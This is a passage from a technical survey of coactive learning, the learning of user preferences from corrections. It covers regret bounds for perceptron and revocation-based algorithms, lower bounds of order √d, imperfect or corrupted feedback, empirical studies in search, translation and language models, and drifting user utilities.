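Earlier proofs bounded this sum using the logarithm of the determinant of H, which grows like d log T. Cai and colleagues instead use the trace of H^(−1/2), which is the sum of 1/√h over the eigenvalues h of H. This trace starts at d, is never negative, and drops by at least τs_t²/4 in every round, so the s_t² sum to at most 4d/τ.

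This works only because the second line of the update divides by s_t. With a single attribute, H is a number h, and s_t² = 1/h. If τ = 1, h goes 1, 2, 3 and so on without the division, and the sum of 1/h is about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million. With the division, h grows by √h each round, going 1, 2, 3.4, 5.3, 7.6 and so on, and the sum never reaches 3.

The values τ = 1/(6d) and η = R/(2√3·d) satisfy all the conditions and give a total loss of at most 6√3·dR in the game, or about 10.4dR. For a user with unit-length vectors, the bound is twice that, about 21d.

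### Revoking old updates

The factor d comes from the small step size. In both variable-metric proofs the total loss is a constant multiple of R²/η, so longer steps would give a better bound, but the condition τD_t ≤ η prevents them. A stretch permanently increases the distance to w*, so stretches have to be weak, which allows the sum of the s_t² to become large. The step size then has to be of order R/d to compensate. This is a weakness of the algorithm with these settings, because even if every correction points in the same direction, the weights need about d steps to cover the initial distance R, and the loss in the meantime is of order dR.

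Stronger stretches don't help if they stay in place. Gupta and colleagues consider an adversary who always answers with the same direction, straight towards w*. With their stronger stretches, H along this direction grows by a factor of 9/8 every round, so each step is 8/9 as long as the one before. The steps add up to at most 3R/√d. For a hundred attributes that is 0.3R, so the weights never get closer than 0.7R to w* and the system loses at least 0.7R in every round.

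Their solution is to undo each stretch once it is no longer needed. Each stretch has a slab, the set of points within 4ηs_t² of where the algorithm made the stretch, measured along v_t. When the weights leave the slab, the algorithm removes that stretch from H. If this happens partway through a step, the rest of the step uses the new H and changes direction accordingly. As a result, the weights don't become ever harder to move along a direction that corrections keep confirming.

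In the proof, making a stretch adds a penalty to D_t² that depends on the square of r_t. Removing it later refunds an amount that contains the same square, so the squares cancel. What remains is at most ηr_t, again half of the progress. The refund also covers the cost η²s_t² of the step before the stretch, provided the removal happens exactly at the edge of the slab. Only stretches that the algorithm never removes leave a cost, and an argument with the trace of H⁻¹ shows that their s_t² add up to at most 9d. Altogether,

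```
η · Σ r_t  ≤  R² + (81/8) · d η²
```

With η = R/(3√d), the right side is 17R²/8. Dividing by η gives a total loss of at most 6.4R√d in the game. Doubling this bound for the user gives 12.75√d, which Gupta and colleagues round up to 13√d.

### Why no algorithm can do better than √d

The matching lower bound uses the same adversary as the √T lower bound for coactive learning, but stops after d rounds. In round i, the adversary offers a choice between e_i and −e_i. Each entry of w* has size 1/√d and a sign chosen by coin toss, so any system is wrong half the time on average. Each wrong choice adds 2/√d to the regret, so the expected regret over d rounds is √d. For a hundred attributes, the lower bound is 10 and the upper bound is 130.

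With d attributes and T rounds, the best possible total regret grows like the smaller of √T and √d. The perceptron is optimal up to a constant factor in the first d rounds, because each round can involve a new attribute. After that, a system can do better by remembering what it has learned about each attribute. Shivaswamy and Joachims set d = T in their lower bound, so √d and √T are equal and the result doesn't contradict an upper bound that is independent of T.

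Two of the papers state lower bounds proportional to d, but these are consistent with the √d algorithms because they are for longer vectors. Sakaue and colleagues, who introduced this construction for inverse optimization, use attribute vectors whose length grows like √d, and Dewasurendra lets w* have length √d. When these vectors are scaled to unit length, both lower bounds are of order √d.

More detailed answers from the user wouldn't lower the best total loss in the game. Cai and colleagues prove that it is still √d·R even if the learner finds out r_t after every round, which amounts to the user reporting exactly how much each correction improved the proposal. The loss comes from the system having to propose something before it hears anything about a new attribute.

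### What follows for ordinary corrections

An employee who edits an email rarely produces the best one possible, so a theorem that assumes perfect users would rarely apply to her. However, the reduction to the cutting-plane game only needs the inequality w*·Δ_t ≥ 0, which holds whenever the correction is at least as good as the proposal. Both variable-metric proofs therefore work unchanged for imperfect corrections, except that they bound the user's total gain instead of the regret. Cai and colleagues point this out for their algorithm, and Gupta and colleagues for theirs. Sakaue's √d proof requires the user to provide the best object every time.

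Neither paper connects this to α-informative feedback, but the step is short. *Derivation:* suppose the feedback is strictly α-informative, so that in every round the user's gain is at least α times the regret. No correction is then worse than the proposal, and the total gain is at most 13√d. Hence

```
α · (cumulative regret)  ≤  total gain  ≤  13√d
cumulative regret        ≤  13√d / α
```

This bound measures regret against the best available object, which the user may never show the system. As with the perceptron, the algorithm doesn't need α as an input. If the user sometimes falls short of the fraction α but never makes the proposal worse, the same steps give a bound of (13√d + Σξ_t)/α. Corrections that make the proposal worse need a separate argument. As in the perceptron theorem, the system must find the exact best object under its weights, and the correction must belong to the choice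 set.

With unit-length vectors, the perceptron's cumulative regret is at most 2√T/α. For a hundred attributes and α = 0.1, the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Rounds | Perceptron, 2√T/α | With revocation, 13√d/α |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,300 |
| 4,225 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 6,325 | 1,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,300 |

With 100 attributes, the two bounds cross near T = 4,200. The horizon-free bound is uninformative for the first 650 rounds, because a system can lose at most 2 per round even if it never learns. In general, setting 2√T equal to 13√d gives T = 42d, whatever α is, so with the three attributes of the email example the bounds cross after about 127 rounds. An employee who answers forty complaints a day gets there within the first week, but someone who corrects a quarterly report would need more than 30 years. These are worst-case guarantees,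 and the perceptron may well do better in practice long after round 4,200.

### When some attributes don't matter

A system may measure a thousand attributes although its users only change a few. Cai and colleagues give a version of their algorithm whose total regret is at most 84k, where k is the number of dimensions that the corrections span. For a given k, this bound does not depend on d, the number of attributes. The algorithm starts by guessing k = 1. Whenever the corrections span as many dimensions as the current guess, it doubles the guess, up to d, and restarts. If drafts and edits differ only in brevity, formality and warmth, k is 3 and the bound is 252, compared with 411 for the 13√d bound at d = 1,000.

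Knowing something about w* in advance can also lower the bound. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, November 2026) extends revocation to general convex losses and replaces √d with a measure of the width of the set of possible weights. For a ball, the width is of order √d. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, it is of order log(d + 1), so going from a thousand attributes to a million roughly doubles the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims's bound for their multiplicative algorithm depends on d in a similar way but also grows with T.

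### Utilities that are not weighted sums

An apology may improve an email only if the email isn't too long, and fixed weights on length and apology can't express that. One solution is to add the combination as another attribute. A kernel can do this implicitly, possibly with infinitely many attributes. Sakaue covers this case with a bound that replaces d log T with the logarithm of a determinant calculated from the corrections. This term stays small if the corrections mostly resemble one another.

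Dewasurendra replaces weights with a class of possible utility functions and looks at the regret each would assign to each object. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of candidates such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. For linear utilities with d weights, N(ε) is at most (3/ε)^d, so its logarithm grows at most linearly with d. In general, this logarithm replaces the number of attributes.

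The algorithm scores each object by the total weight of the candidates that assign it a regret of at most ε, and the system presents the object with the highest score. After the user chooses an object, the system deletes every candidate that assigns that choice a regret above ε. It then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that assigns the system's object a regret above ε. The total weight never increases, because the user's choice scored no higher than the system's object. The candidate closest to the true utility is never deleted, and its weight doubles whenever the system loses more than 2ε, which can happen at most log₂ N(ε) times.

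With a single tolerance ε, the smaller losses remain uncontrolled and can add up to 2εT. Choosing ε near 1/T keeps them small but leads back to d log T. Dewasurendra therefore combines the votes of candidates for all tolerances 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Halving the tolerance adds about d to the number of possible mistakes but halves the loss from each. The sum over all tolerances converges, and for utilities between 0 and 1 with N(ε) ≤ (A/ε)^d, the total regret is at most d(log₂ A + 3) + 2.

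He tested this with two attributes and an adversary that always picked the hardest available question. After 512 rounds, the combined vote had lost 2.07 on average, compared with 21.3 for a single tolerance of 1/32 and 88.9 for 1/4. A second test used film ratings from ten people, with the highest-rated film out of ten as the user's choice. Over 256 rounds, the vote lost 3.5 and an ordinary learner with explicit weights lost 7.7. The people's own choices lost 14.8, but this was measured by a utility function he had fitted to their ratings, so it doesn't mean that the system's choices suited their taste better than their own did.

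The theorem for the vote assumes that the user returns the best object. A second theorem allows worse choices and adds little more than their total shortfall to the bound. *Derivation:* under strictly α-informative feedback, this shortfall is at most (1 − α) times the system's own regret. Moving that term to the other side of the inequality gives a horizon-free bound of order d·log(A/α)/α². This bound is weaker than the linear one because the factor from α is at least 100 instead of 10 at α = 0.1. The system also has to know α in advance. But the bound shows that total loss can be finite even when utility isn't a weighted sum.

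The bound on total regret depends on the class of utility functions. If utility comes from a table of weights for every pairing of m user attributes with n item attributes, and the table has rank r, meaning that r underlying patterns generate it, the bound is of order r(m + n) instead of mn. With a thousand attributes on each side and five patterns, that is ten thousand instead of a million. For neural networks with p weights, the bound is at least 3p times the range of the utility, so with a billion weights it is uninformative for the first three billion corrections. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and Dewasurendra gives a polynomial-time version only for utilities that vary along one parameter.

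## How good must the corrections be, and do real users supply them?

The horizon-free bounds apply to users who never make a proposal worse, and few people edit that reliably. Weak corrections, such as leaving most of a bad draft alone, slow learning. Random errors, such as spoiling a good draft by accident, can cancel out over many rounds. Systematic errors, such as making the same mistake every day, add up for as long as the user keeps making them.

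### Weak corrections

If feedback is strictly α-informative, the bound on total regret is proportional to 1/α, but the number of rounds needed to bring the bound on average regret down to a given level can grow faster. With R and ‖w*‖ equal to 1, the perceptron's bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after 400 rounds if α = 1, but after 40,000 if α = 0.1, because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. For the algorithm with revocation and a hundred attributes, the same reduction in α raises the number of rounds from 1,300 to 13,000.

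These figures are based on a user who does only the minimum in every round, unlike the simulated searchers mentioned earlier. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this case with film ratings, using a simulated viewer who always returned the worst film that still met the α condition. Weak corrections slowed learning but didn't prevent it, since average regret fell towards zero for every α they tried, though much faster for large ones. With a moderate α, a few dozen recommendations reduced it substantially.

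### Random errors

The expected version of the α condition allows for some harmful edits. In the earlier example, one edit in five made the draft worse by 1.4, but the draft was 3.0 short of the best reply. Suppose that after some months the drafts are only 0.3 short. Even if four edits in five now recover the full 0.3, the user's expected gain is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.4 = −0.04, so her edits make the drafts worse on average even though her error rate hasn't changed. The theorem's guarantee holds despite random errors only if the damage they do shrinks along with the regret.

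A small example shows what happens otherwise. *Derivation:* suppose that every complaint allows the same two replies, one worth 1 more than the other, and that the employee returns the better one 70 percent of the time, whichever the system presents. When the preference perceptron presents the better reply, there is a 30 percent chance that she replaces it, which moves the weights one step towards the worse one. When it presents the worse reply, there is a 70 percent chance of a step back. If she changes nothing, the weights stay put. The weights therefore hover around the point where the two replies tie. In the long run steps in the two directions must be equally frequent, so

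```
0.3 · (share of rounds with the better reply)  =  0.7 · (share with the worse reply)
```

and the system presents the worse reply in 30 percent of all rounds, forever. The regret bound gives the same figure. The feedback on the worse reply is informative in expectation with α = 0.7 and no slack, while the feedback on the better reply has an expected slack of 0.3. Since the system presents the better reply in 70 percent of rounds, the average slack is 0.21, and dividing by α gives 0.3.

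The perceptron does badly here because it doesn't update when the user accepts a draft. Another system using the same feedback could count how often each reply comes back, including rounds where the user changes nothing, and present the more frequent one. On average, it would choose the worse reply in only about three rounds in total, however long the interaction lasted.

Counting works only if the same choice keeps returning. Sakaue proves a comparable result for changing contexts in a related problem called contextual search. The learner sees a vector φ of d attributes, predicts its value w*·φ, and is told only whether the prediction was too high or too low. Each answer is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, where κ is above 0 and unknown to the learner. The expected sum of all prediction errors is at most of order √d/κ², for any number of rounds, and no algorithm can achieve a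 better order. If one answer in ten is wrong, κ is 0.8 and the factor 1/κ² is about 1.6. The factor rises to 25 if 40 percent are wrong, and to 100 if 45 percent are. An earlier analysis by Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider gave a bound of order d²⁵ for fixed κ.

The argument is short. Let A be the expected sum of the prediction errors. A correct answer about a prediction that is off by e adds e to the learner's regret against w*, as this algorithm measures it, and a wrong answer subtracts e. Correct answers are more frequent, so the expected regret is at least κA. The algorithm keeps its regret below a constant times √d + √(√d · N), where N is the total that wrong answers subtract, and N can be no more than A in expectation. Hence

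```
κA  ≤  constant · ( √d + √(√d · A) )
```

The left side grows faster in A than the right, so A cannot exceed a constant times √d/κ².

This works because a wrong answer about a nearly correct prediction is only a small error. For example, a user who says "too high" when the right value is just above the prediction is only slightly wrong. Edits have no such limit, because a careless user can delete the only important sentence from a nearly perfect email.

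### Systematic errors and corruption

Suppose the employee adds a paragraph of legal boilerplate to every reply out of habit, although by her own standards it makes the reply slightly worse. The system can't distinguish this habit from a preference, so it will start adding the paragraph itself. Each round adds slack, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The perceptron's regret bound divides slack by α, so if α is 0.1, an average slack of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the bound on average regret. Slack also arises when the user cares about an attribute that the system doesn't measure, which needs separate treatment.

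The horizon-free algorithms also tolerate wrong corrections. In the cutting-plane game, Gupta and colleagues measure corruption by C, the total amount by which wrong answers violate the rule that the loss r_t is never negative. The positive losses still add up to at most a constant times R√d + C. The algorithm doesn't need the value of C, whereas the earlier version by Cai and colleagues needs an upper limit on C in advance, and its bound has d in place of √d.

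Only one step of the proof changes. The terms proportional to r_t contribute at most −ηr_t for a legal answer and at most 3η|r_t| for a wrong one, where η is the step size. Carrying these bounds through the rest of the proof gives a total of at most 6.4R√d + 3C.

The algorithm with revocation can recover from a wrong correction because it never rules out any weights. A wrong correction moves the weights in a bad direction and stretches the metric, but later corrections can undo both. The older methods cut away the part of the region that a correction contradicts, so a single wrong correction can permanently remove w*.

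Suppose an edit changes the draft's attributes by Δ_t and makes the draft worse by h_t. The game uses only the direction of Δ_t, so it divides by ‖Δ_t‖, and the edit violates the rule by up to h_t/‖Δ_t‖. An edit that spoils one detail can therefore count as heavily as one that ruins the whole email. Sakaue's November algorithm avoids this problem by using Δ_t at its actual length.

*Derivation:* let C now be the sum of the h_t, the total amount by which wrong corrections are worse than what the system had proposed. As in the reduction to the cutting-plane game, (w* − w_t)·Δ_t is at least w*·Δ_t, and so never less than −h_t. The negative terms in Sakaue's bound therefore add up to at most C. For unit-length vectors, the user's total gain, with harmful edits counted as negative, is at most c(√d + d^(1/4)√C) for some constant c. Together with the definition of α-informative feedback, this gives

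```
cumulative regret  ≤  (1/α) · [ Σ ξ_t + c · ( √d + d^(1/4) · √C ) ]
```

With no harmful edits, C is zero and the bound has the same form as the earlier one for users who sometimes fall short of α. A harmful edit appears in the bound both in the slack, at its full size, and under the square root. The regret from being misled by wrong corrections therefore grows more slowly than the corrections' own shortfall.

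### Why the user's mistakes stay in the bound

Sakaue considers users who are supposed to return the best object, and measures their mistakes by D, the total utility by which their choices fall short of the best available. The system's regret relative to the user's actual choices is then at most of order √d + d^(1/4)√D. With d = 100 attributes and the constant left out, this is 20 if D = 10, 110 if D = 1,000 and about 1,010 if D = 100,000. The system's average performance therefore catches up with the user's even if she keeps making mistakes.

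Regret against the true optimum contains D as a separate term. In each round, the gap between the best object and the system's proposal consists of two parts:

```
best − proposal  =  (best − user's choice)  +  (user's choice − proposal)
```

Over all rounds, the first bracket sums to D and the second sums to the regret relative to the user's choices. The second sum can be negative, because a system that averages out random slips may outperform the person who makes them. The system that counted replies outperformed its user in this way. But a guarantee for every possible user can't rely on the second sum being negative.

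This derivation again uses the two replies that differ by 1. For a hundred rounds, an employee who has stopped reading tosses a coin to choose which reply to return, and afterwards she corrects perfectly. The coin tosses don't depend on which reply she prefers, so the system cannot learn her preference during those rounds. Whatever the system does, an employee with at least one of the two possible preferences receives the worse reply at least half the time on average, so her expected regret is at least 50. Her own choices are also wrong half the time, so D is 50 on average. She makes a reply worse only when the system presents the better one and the coin picks the other. This happens in at most a quarter of the rounds on average, so C averages at most 25. Her expected regret is therefore at least the average D and at least twice the average C.

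Any guarantee against the true optimum must therefore account for the user's errors, unless it assumes something about how those errors arise. Whether the errors matter in practice depends on how large they are and whether they shrink as the system improves.

### What clicks reveal

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested their assumption on real behaviour, using data from a web search study. Sixteen undergraduates each used Google to answer ten questions, five that required finding a particular page and five that required finding information. They averaged 2.2 searches and 1.8 clicks per question. To obtain a correction, the researchers took the results of the first search and moved every result the student had clicked while working on that question to the top. The students never saw this new ranking. Five assessors had ordered each question's results by relevance, and the researchers used these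 judgements to compute a standard score that gives more weight to the top positions.

The corrected ranking scored higher in about 60 percent of cases and lower in about 10 percent. In most of the ties, the ranking hadn't changed, because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. If the gains and losses were similar in size, these rates would be more than enough for a positive expected gain.

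The researchers also checked whether the corrections depended on the quality of the original ranking. About a third of the students received Google's top ten in reverse order, and another third received them with the first two results swapped. The clicks were informative in all three groups. This is evidence that people can correct poor proposals, but the theory predicts the most trouble with very good ones, and the experiment didn't include rankings better than Google's.

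The study shows that clicks usually indicate an improvement. It doesn't report α, which would require comparing each gain with the largest possible gain. The score also reflects the assessors' judgement, which may differ from that of the student who was searching.

In a second experiment, Shivaswamy and Joachims used a Yahoo data set in which people had rated web pages from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfect). The system modeled utility as a weighted sum of page attributes, and no choice of weights could reproduce the ratings exactly. A simulated searcher looked through the top ten results and moved the best five to the top. Average regret went to zero when she chose them by the best-fitting weighted sum, but settled above zero when she chose them by the ratings, as expected from the slack term. The perceptron still had lower regret over most of the run than a ranking support vector machine, a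 standard batch method, and took 30 minutes instead of 20 hours.

Real clicks are also systematically biased, because people click on results partly for being near the top, even if a lower one is more relevant. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that existing coactive algorithms can become unstable and ineffective when such biases and noise are significant. It proposes an algorithm that slightly alters the rankings it presents, and proves a bound on the algorithm's average regret. The algorithm also did substantially better than existing methods on benchmarks and in a study with users of a live search engine.

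The two-reply example shows one reason why alterations can help. The perceptron stalled there because it mostly presented the better reply, so most of the corrections it received were mistakes. *Derivation:* suppose it presents each reply half the time at random. Users then correctly replace the worse reply in 35 percent of rounds and wrongly replace the better one in 15 percent, so the weights keep moving towards the better reply. Randomizing also helps against position bias. If two neighbouring results each appear in the higher position half the time, both benefit from it equally, and any remaining difference in clicks comes from the results themselves.

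Presenting the worse of two emails half the time makes a system much less useful, whereas swapping two neighbouring search results does little harm because the searcher still sees both. Perturbation is therefore less attractive for a system that presents a single object, such as an email or a plan, unless it can find alternatives that are nearly as good.

### Post-edited translations and robot trajectories

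Professional translators have long corrected machine output, and some of their corrections are available as data. Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015), in *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation*, used 10,881 French sentences with English machine translations and human corrections. They fitted a utility function with 14 attributes to 2,000 of the corrected sentences. A simulated user then looked through the system's 1,000 highest-scoring translations of each sentence and returned the first that met the condition for α = 0.1, 0.5 or 1. As in the search simulations, stronger feedback led to faster learning, but the difference between the smallest and largest α was much less than tenfold.

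They also checked whether an improvement in the fitted utility would count as an improvement for a human translator. They counted the word edits separating the proposal and the simulated correction from the human's corrected sentence. Of the 6,881 training sentences, 5,725 had a correction that met the condition strictly at α = 0.1. Of these corrections, 52 percent were closer to the human version than the proposal was, and 24 percent were further away. Another 1,155 sentences had corrections that met the condition only with slack. Of those, 33 percent were closer and 47 percent were further away.

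Across all these sentences, about half of the corrections brought the translation closer to what the human wrote, and more than a quarter took it further away. A correction can satisfy the theorem's condition perfectly under the fitted utility and still make the translation worse for the translator, although the number of edits is only a rough measure of quality. The experiment used the human corrections to fit and check the utility function, so it doesn't show how large α is for professional translators.

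A correction can also be too good, because the perceptron proof requires that the system could have produced the corrected object. In *A Coactive Learning View of Online Structured Prediction in SMT*, Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen note that their system cannot produce most reference translations. A light correction takes the translator less work and is more likely to be something the system can produce. Asking people for a small improvement may therefore give the system more usable feedback than asking for the best possible answer.

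In coactive learning experiments on robot manipulation, people could teach two robots their preferences for household chores and grocery checkout with a few corrections, which took a few minutes. The number of corrections people need depends on α but doesn't reveal it. When a person moves the robot's arm away from a laptop, we learn that the new path is better, but not how much of the possible improvement she has made.

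### Language models and simulated users

For language models, Tucker and colleagues extend the regret bound beyond weighted sums. Total regret is at most (slack + loss)/α, where the loss is that of a learner predicting which of two responses the user prefers. For the perceptron, this loss is 2R‖w*‖√T. Deep neural networks have no comparable formula, so researchers have to test experimentally whether the loss stays small.

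Collecting enough edits from people would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated the user with a second language model. They trained it on human preference data and used the preferences implicit in its training as the true utility. In one version of the experiment, this model sampled several responses and returned the worst one that was still better than the proposal. In another, it rewrote only the last few tokens of the proposal. Changing the last five tokens of a summary was enough for the system to learn.

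To test robustness, Tucker and colleagues let the simulated user return its best attempt even when this was worse than the proposal. The share of these harmful corrections rose during training, because good proposals are harder to improve. It exceeded 35 percent for summaries and 45 percent for an assistant that answers requests. This had little effect on the final models' performance. With or without the harmful corrections, the summarizer beat the original model in 67 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and the assistant did so in 59 percent. The harmful corrections did make the models' responses somewhat less similar to the simulated user's.

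These error rates are weak evidence about C, which depends on how much damage the errors do. When the simulated user failed to improve a response, it returned the best of its attempts, so the correction was often only slightly worse. The damage was similarly limited in a further test on film reviews, where the researchers deliberately added wrong corrections until about 40 percent were harmful, because the wrong correction was normally the best candidate that scored below the proposal. A person who misunderstands a contract may do far more harm with a single edit.

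The only estimate of α in these studies also comes from the film reviews. Tucker and colleagues varied the strength of the feedback and calculated α from the simulated user's utility. The best possible review is unknown, so they compared each correction with the best of a hundred sampled reviews, which overestimates α. Learning succeeded at every strength they tried and was faster with stronger feedback.

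Misra and colleagues measure the quality of edits with a different number, γ_min, the smallest probability with which the user turns a draft into the best possible response. It follows that if the user never makes a draft worse, her feedback is expected α-informative with α = γ_min. The reverse doesn't hold, because a user who always makes up half of the shortfall but never reaches the best response has α = 0.5 and γ_min = 0.

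Another assumption is that the user is more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, and that the ratio of these two probabilities equals the ratio of an ideal model's probabilities of writing the better text and the worse one. Under these assumptions, each pass of editing brings the distribution of texts closer to the ideal, multiplying the remaining distance by at most 1 − γ_min.

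Their theory quantifies how imitation goes wrong when users only partly repair a draft. Even with unlimited data, a model that imitates edited texts may keep an error proportional to 1 − γ_min, while one that learns only that the edit is better than the draft avoids this limit. To test this prediction, Misra and colleagues used a language model to simulate two kinds of users. A strong user edited each text to satisfy all her hidden preferences, while a weak user considered a random selection of them each time. The system trained on 20,000 edits for summaries or 10,000 for emails, then worked with a strong user for 200 rounds. The table shows how much editing the texts still needed on average, relative to their length, so lower is better.

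| Training method | Summaries, strong editors | Summaries, weak editors | Emails, strong editors | Emails, weak editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edit to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

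For summaries, imitation nearly halved the amount of editing when trained on strong editors, but barely reduced it when trained on weak ones. Learning from preferences was less sensitive to weak editors, but with strong ones it made summaries worse than no training. Models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. No single method was best in every setting. The last method in the table treats the trained models as options and learns which to use from the amount of editing. Its largest gap to the best result was smaller than any other method's.

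In the experiment, the quality of the corrections affected which algorithm worked best, but the researchers controlled that quality only indirectly, through the instructions to the simulated user, and did not estimate γ_min. They leave a study with human editors to future work.

### What remains unmeasured

None of these search, translation and language-model studies estimates α for people who correct a system's output for their own use. Estimating it would require the same person to compare the draft, her correction and the best alternative anyone could find, over many rounds. The search data come closest, because the assessors' judgements also determine the best order of the results that a student saw.

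How the errors change over time matters just as much. Tucker and colleagues' simulated users made more errors as the proposals improved, but it is not known how much real users damage drafts that are already good. If the damage shrinks along with the remaining room for improvement, total regret can stay finite. If people keep making changes out of habit or carelessness, the slack grows with every round.

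Without these measurements, the theorems don't give a figure for any particular user. Suppose there are a hundred attributes, the total slack is 20, and no edit makes a draft worse. The horizon-free bound is then 300 if α = 0.5 and 1,500 if α = 0.1, and nobody has measured which α is closer to how people edit.

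## What happens when the user's utility changes?

Suppose the employee who edits email drafts gets a new manager who wants every reply to be formal, so the employee starts putting back the phrases she used to cut. None of the bounds so far covers this case, because they let contexts change arbitrarily, even adversarially, but require w* to stay the same in every round.

In the perceptron proof, a changing w* breaks only the step that adds up the user's gains. The same asymmetry between contexts and weights appears in linear bandits, a related problem where the system sees a noisy numerical reward for each choice. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) notes that a changing set of options adds no difficulty for its algorithm, while changes in the weights need a separate measure of how far they move.

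### Repairing the perceptron proof

Let w*_t be the user's weights in round t. Her total gain is now the sum of w*_t·Δ_t, with a different vector in each term. *Derivation:* since Δ_t equals w_{t+1} − w_t, we can rearrange the sum using summation by parts, the discrete version of integration by parts. The system's weights start at zero, so

```
Σ w*_t·Δ_t  =  w*_T·w_{T+1}  −  Σ (w*_t − w*_{t−1})·w_t
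```

where the last sum runs from t = 2 to T. The first term on the right is the one from the original proof. The second contains every change in the user's weights, multiplied by the system's weights at the time. Those never get longer than 2R√T, because that part of the proof doesn't involve the user's preferences. Let W be the largest length of any w*_t, and P the total distance that the user's weights travel. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to each term gives

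```
total gain  ≤  2R√T · (W + P)
```

If each correction is α-informative for that round's utility, cumulative regret is at most the sum of this bound and the total slack, divided by α. Setting P = 0 recovers the original theorem.

The same change adds more to the regret bound if it comes later, because the perceptron never discounts old corrections and new ones have to outweigh them. With R = W = 1, the system's weights can have a length of 20 after 100 rounds and 200 after 10,000. A user who then reverses all her preferences moves w* by a distance of up to 2, which adds up to 40 to the bound after 100 rounds and up to 400 after 10,000.

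One remedy is to reset the weights to zero every B rounds. The bound then applies to each block separately, with √B in place of √T. Adding up the T/B blocks gives at most 2R(WT/√B + P√B), and choosing B = WT/P makes this 4R√(WPT). The designer needs to know P in advance to choose this B, which balances the loss of useful corrections from frequent resets against the harm of keeping outdated ones too long.

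### Dynamic regret and path length

Regret against a benchmark that may change from round to round is called dynamic regret, and P is called the path length. Both come from *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003). Coactive regret already compares each proposal with the best object of its round, but here the weights that define "best" can change too. Path length measures only the change in the weights, so P stays at zero when they are fixed, even if the best reply is different for every complaint.

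In online convex optimization, a learner repeatedly picks a point and then incurs a convex loss. Zinkevich showed that gradient descent has dynamic regret of order √T(1 + P) in this setting, the same form as the repaired perceptron bound. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, proved that no algorithm can do better than order √(T(1 + P)) and gave a method, Ader, that achieves it without knowing P. Ader runs several copies of gradient descent (eight for 10,000 rounds), each with twice the step size of the previous one, because faster changes call for larger steps. It uses a weighted average of the copies' points and shifts weight towards the copies with the lowest losses.

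Ader also works for corrections, as the following derivation shows. The system uses Ader's point as its weights w_t, presents the best object under them, and assigns any weights w the loss −w·Δ_t. Because the presented object is the best under w_t, w_t·Δ_t is at most zero. The user's gain w*_t·Δ_t is therefore at most (w*_t − w_t)·Δ_t, which is Ader's loss minus the loss of the user's own weights. Summed over all rounds, her gain is at most Ader's dynamic regret.

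The table shows the resulting limits on total gain over 10,000 rounds for unit-length vectors. These limits also bound regret if the user always returns the best object.

| Path length P | Perceptron | Perceptron with resets, P known | Ader, P unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,460 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,980 |
| 25 | 5,200 | 2,000 | 3,660 |
| 400 | 80,200 | 8,000 | 12,650 |

A system that never learns loses at most 20,000, so the perceptron's guarantee is useless in the last row. Ader's guarantee has larger constants but grows much more slowly as P increases.

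Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, proves a bound of order √T(1 + P) for inverse optimization. The bound applies to a loss that measures how well the estimated weights explain the observed decisions, so it doesn't directly limit the utility the user loses. In simulated allocation problems, an estimator that assumed fixed weights adapted too slowly, while one that started over with each decision produced erratic estimates. Penalizing large changes in the weights from one period to the next reduced both problems.

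### When the user only compares

Drift is harder to follow if the user only says which of two proposals is better. In each round, the algorithm in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) picks a random direction, presents two points along it, slightly to either side of the current estimate, and moves the estimate towards the winner. Without knowing P, it achieves dynamic regret of order T^(3/4)·√(1 + P/D), where D is the diameter of the set of possible points. For a fixed P, running sixteen times as many rounds multiplies this bound by eight, but Ader's by only four. A comparison gives one noisy bit about a random direction, whereas a correction gives a whole vector Δ_t.

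Dueling bandit problems usually have K separate options with no attributes. In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) prove a regret bound over T rounds of order √(SKT), up to logarithms, if preferences stay constant within each of S stretches of time and the algorithm knows S. If it doesn't know S, the bound is S√(KT). For gradual change, the bound is of order V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any option's probability of beating another. In each round, their algorithm gives every option a small share of the total weight, so an option with a long losing record can recover quickly when tastes change.

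Such measures can exaggerate how much a change matters. If the ninth and tenth best options swap places, the user's favourite stays the same. According to *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024), Buening and Saha proved a bound of order K√(ST), where S counts only changes of the winner. However, *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) shows that an algorithm can't in general achieve regret that depends only on the shifts that matter, even if one option beats all others in every round. Achieving such regret requires stronger assumptions about how consistently the user ranks the options. In the linear model, path length can also exaggerate a change, since w* can move a long way without changing which object is best.

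### Steady drift makes regret grow linearly

If the user's utility is fixed and there are 25 attributes, the algorithm with revocation has a total regret of at most 13√25 = 65, however long the interaction lasts. No such limit is possible if the utility keeps changing.

*Derivation:* take the adversary from the √d lower bound, who uses one new attribute per round and sets the signs of w* by coin toss. After d rounds it can now toss the coins again and start over. Nothing the system learned in the first block helps in the second. Every block adds at least √d to expected regret, so over T rounds the total is at least

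```
(T / d) · √d  =  T / √d
```

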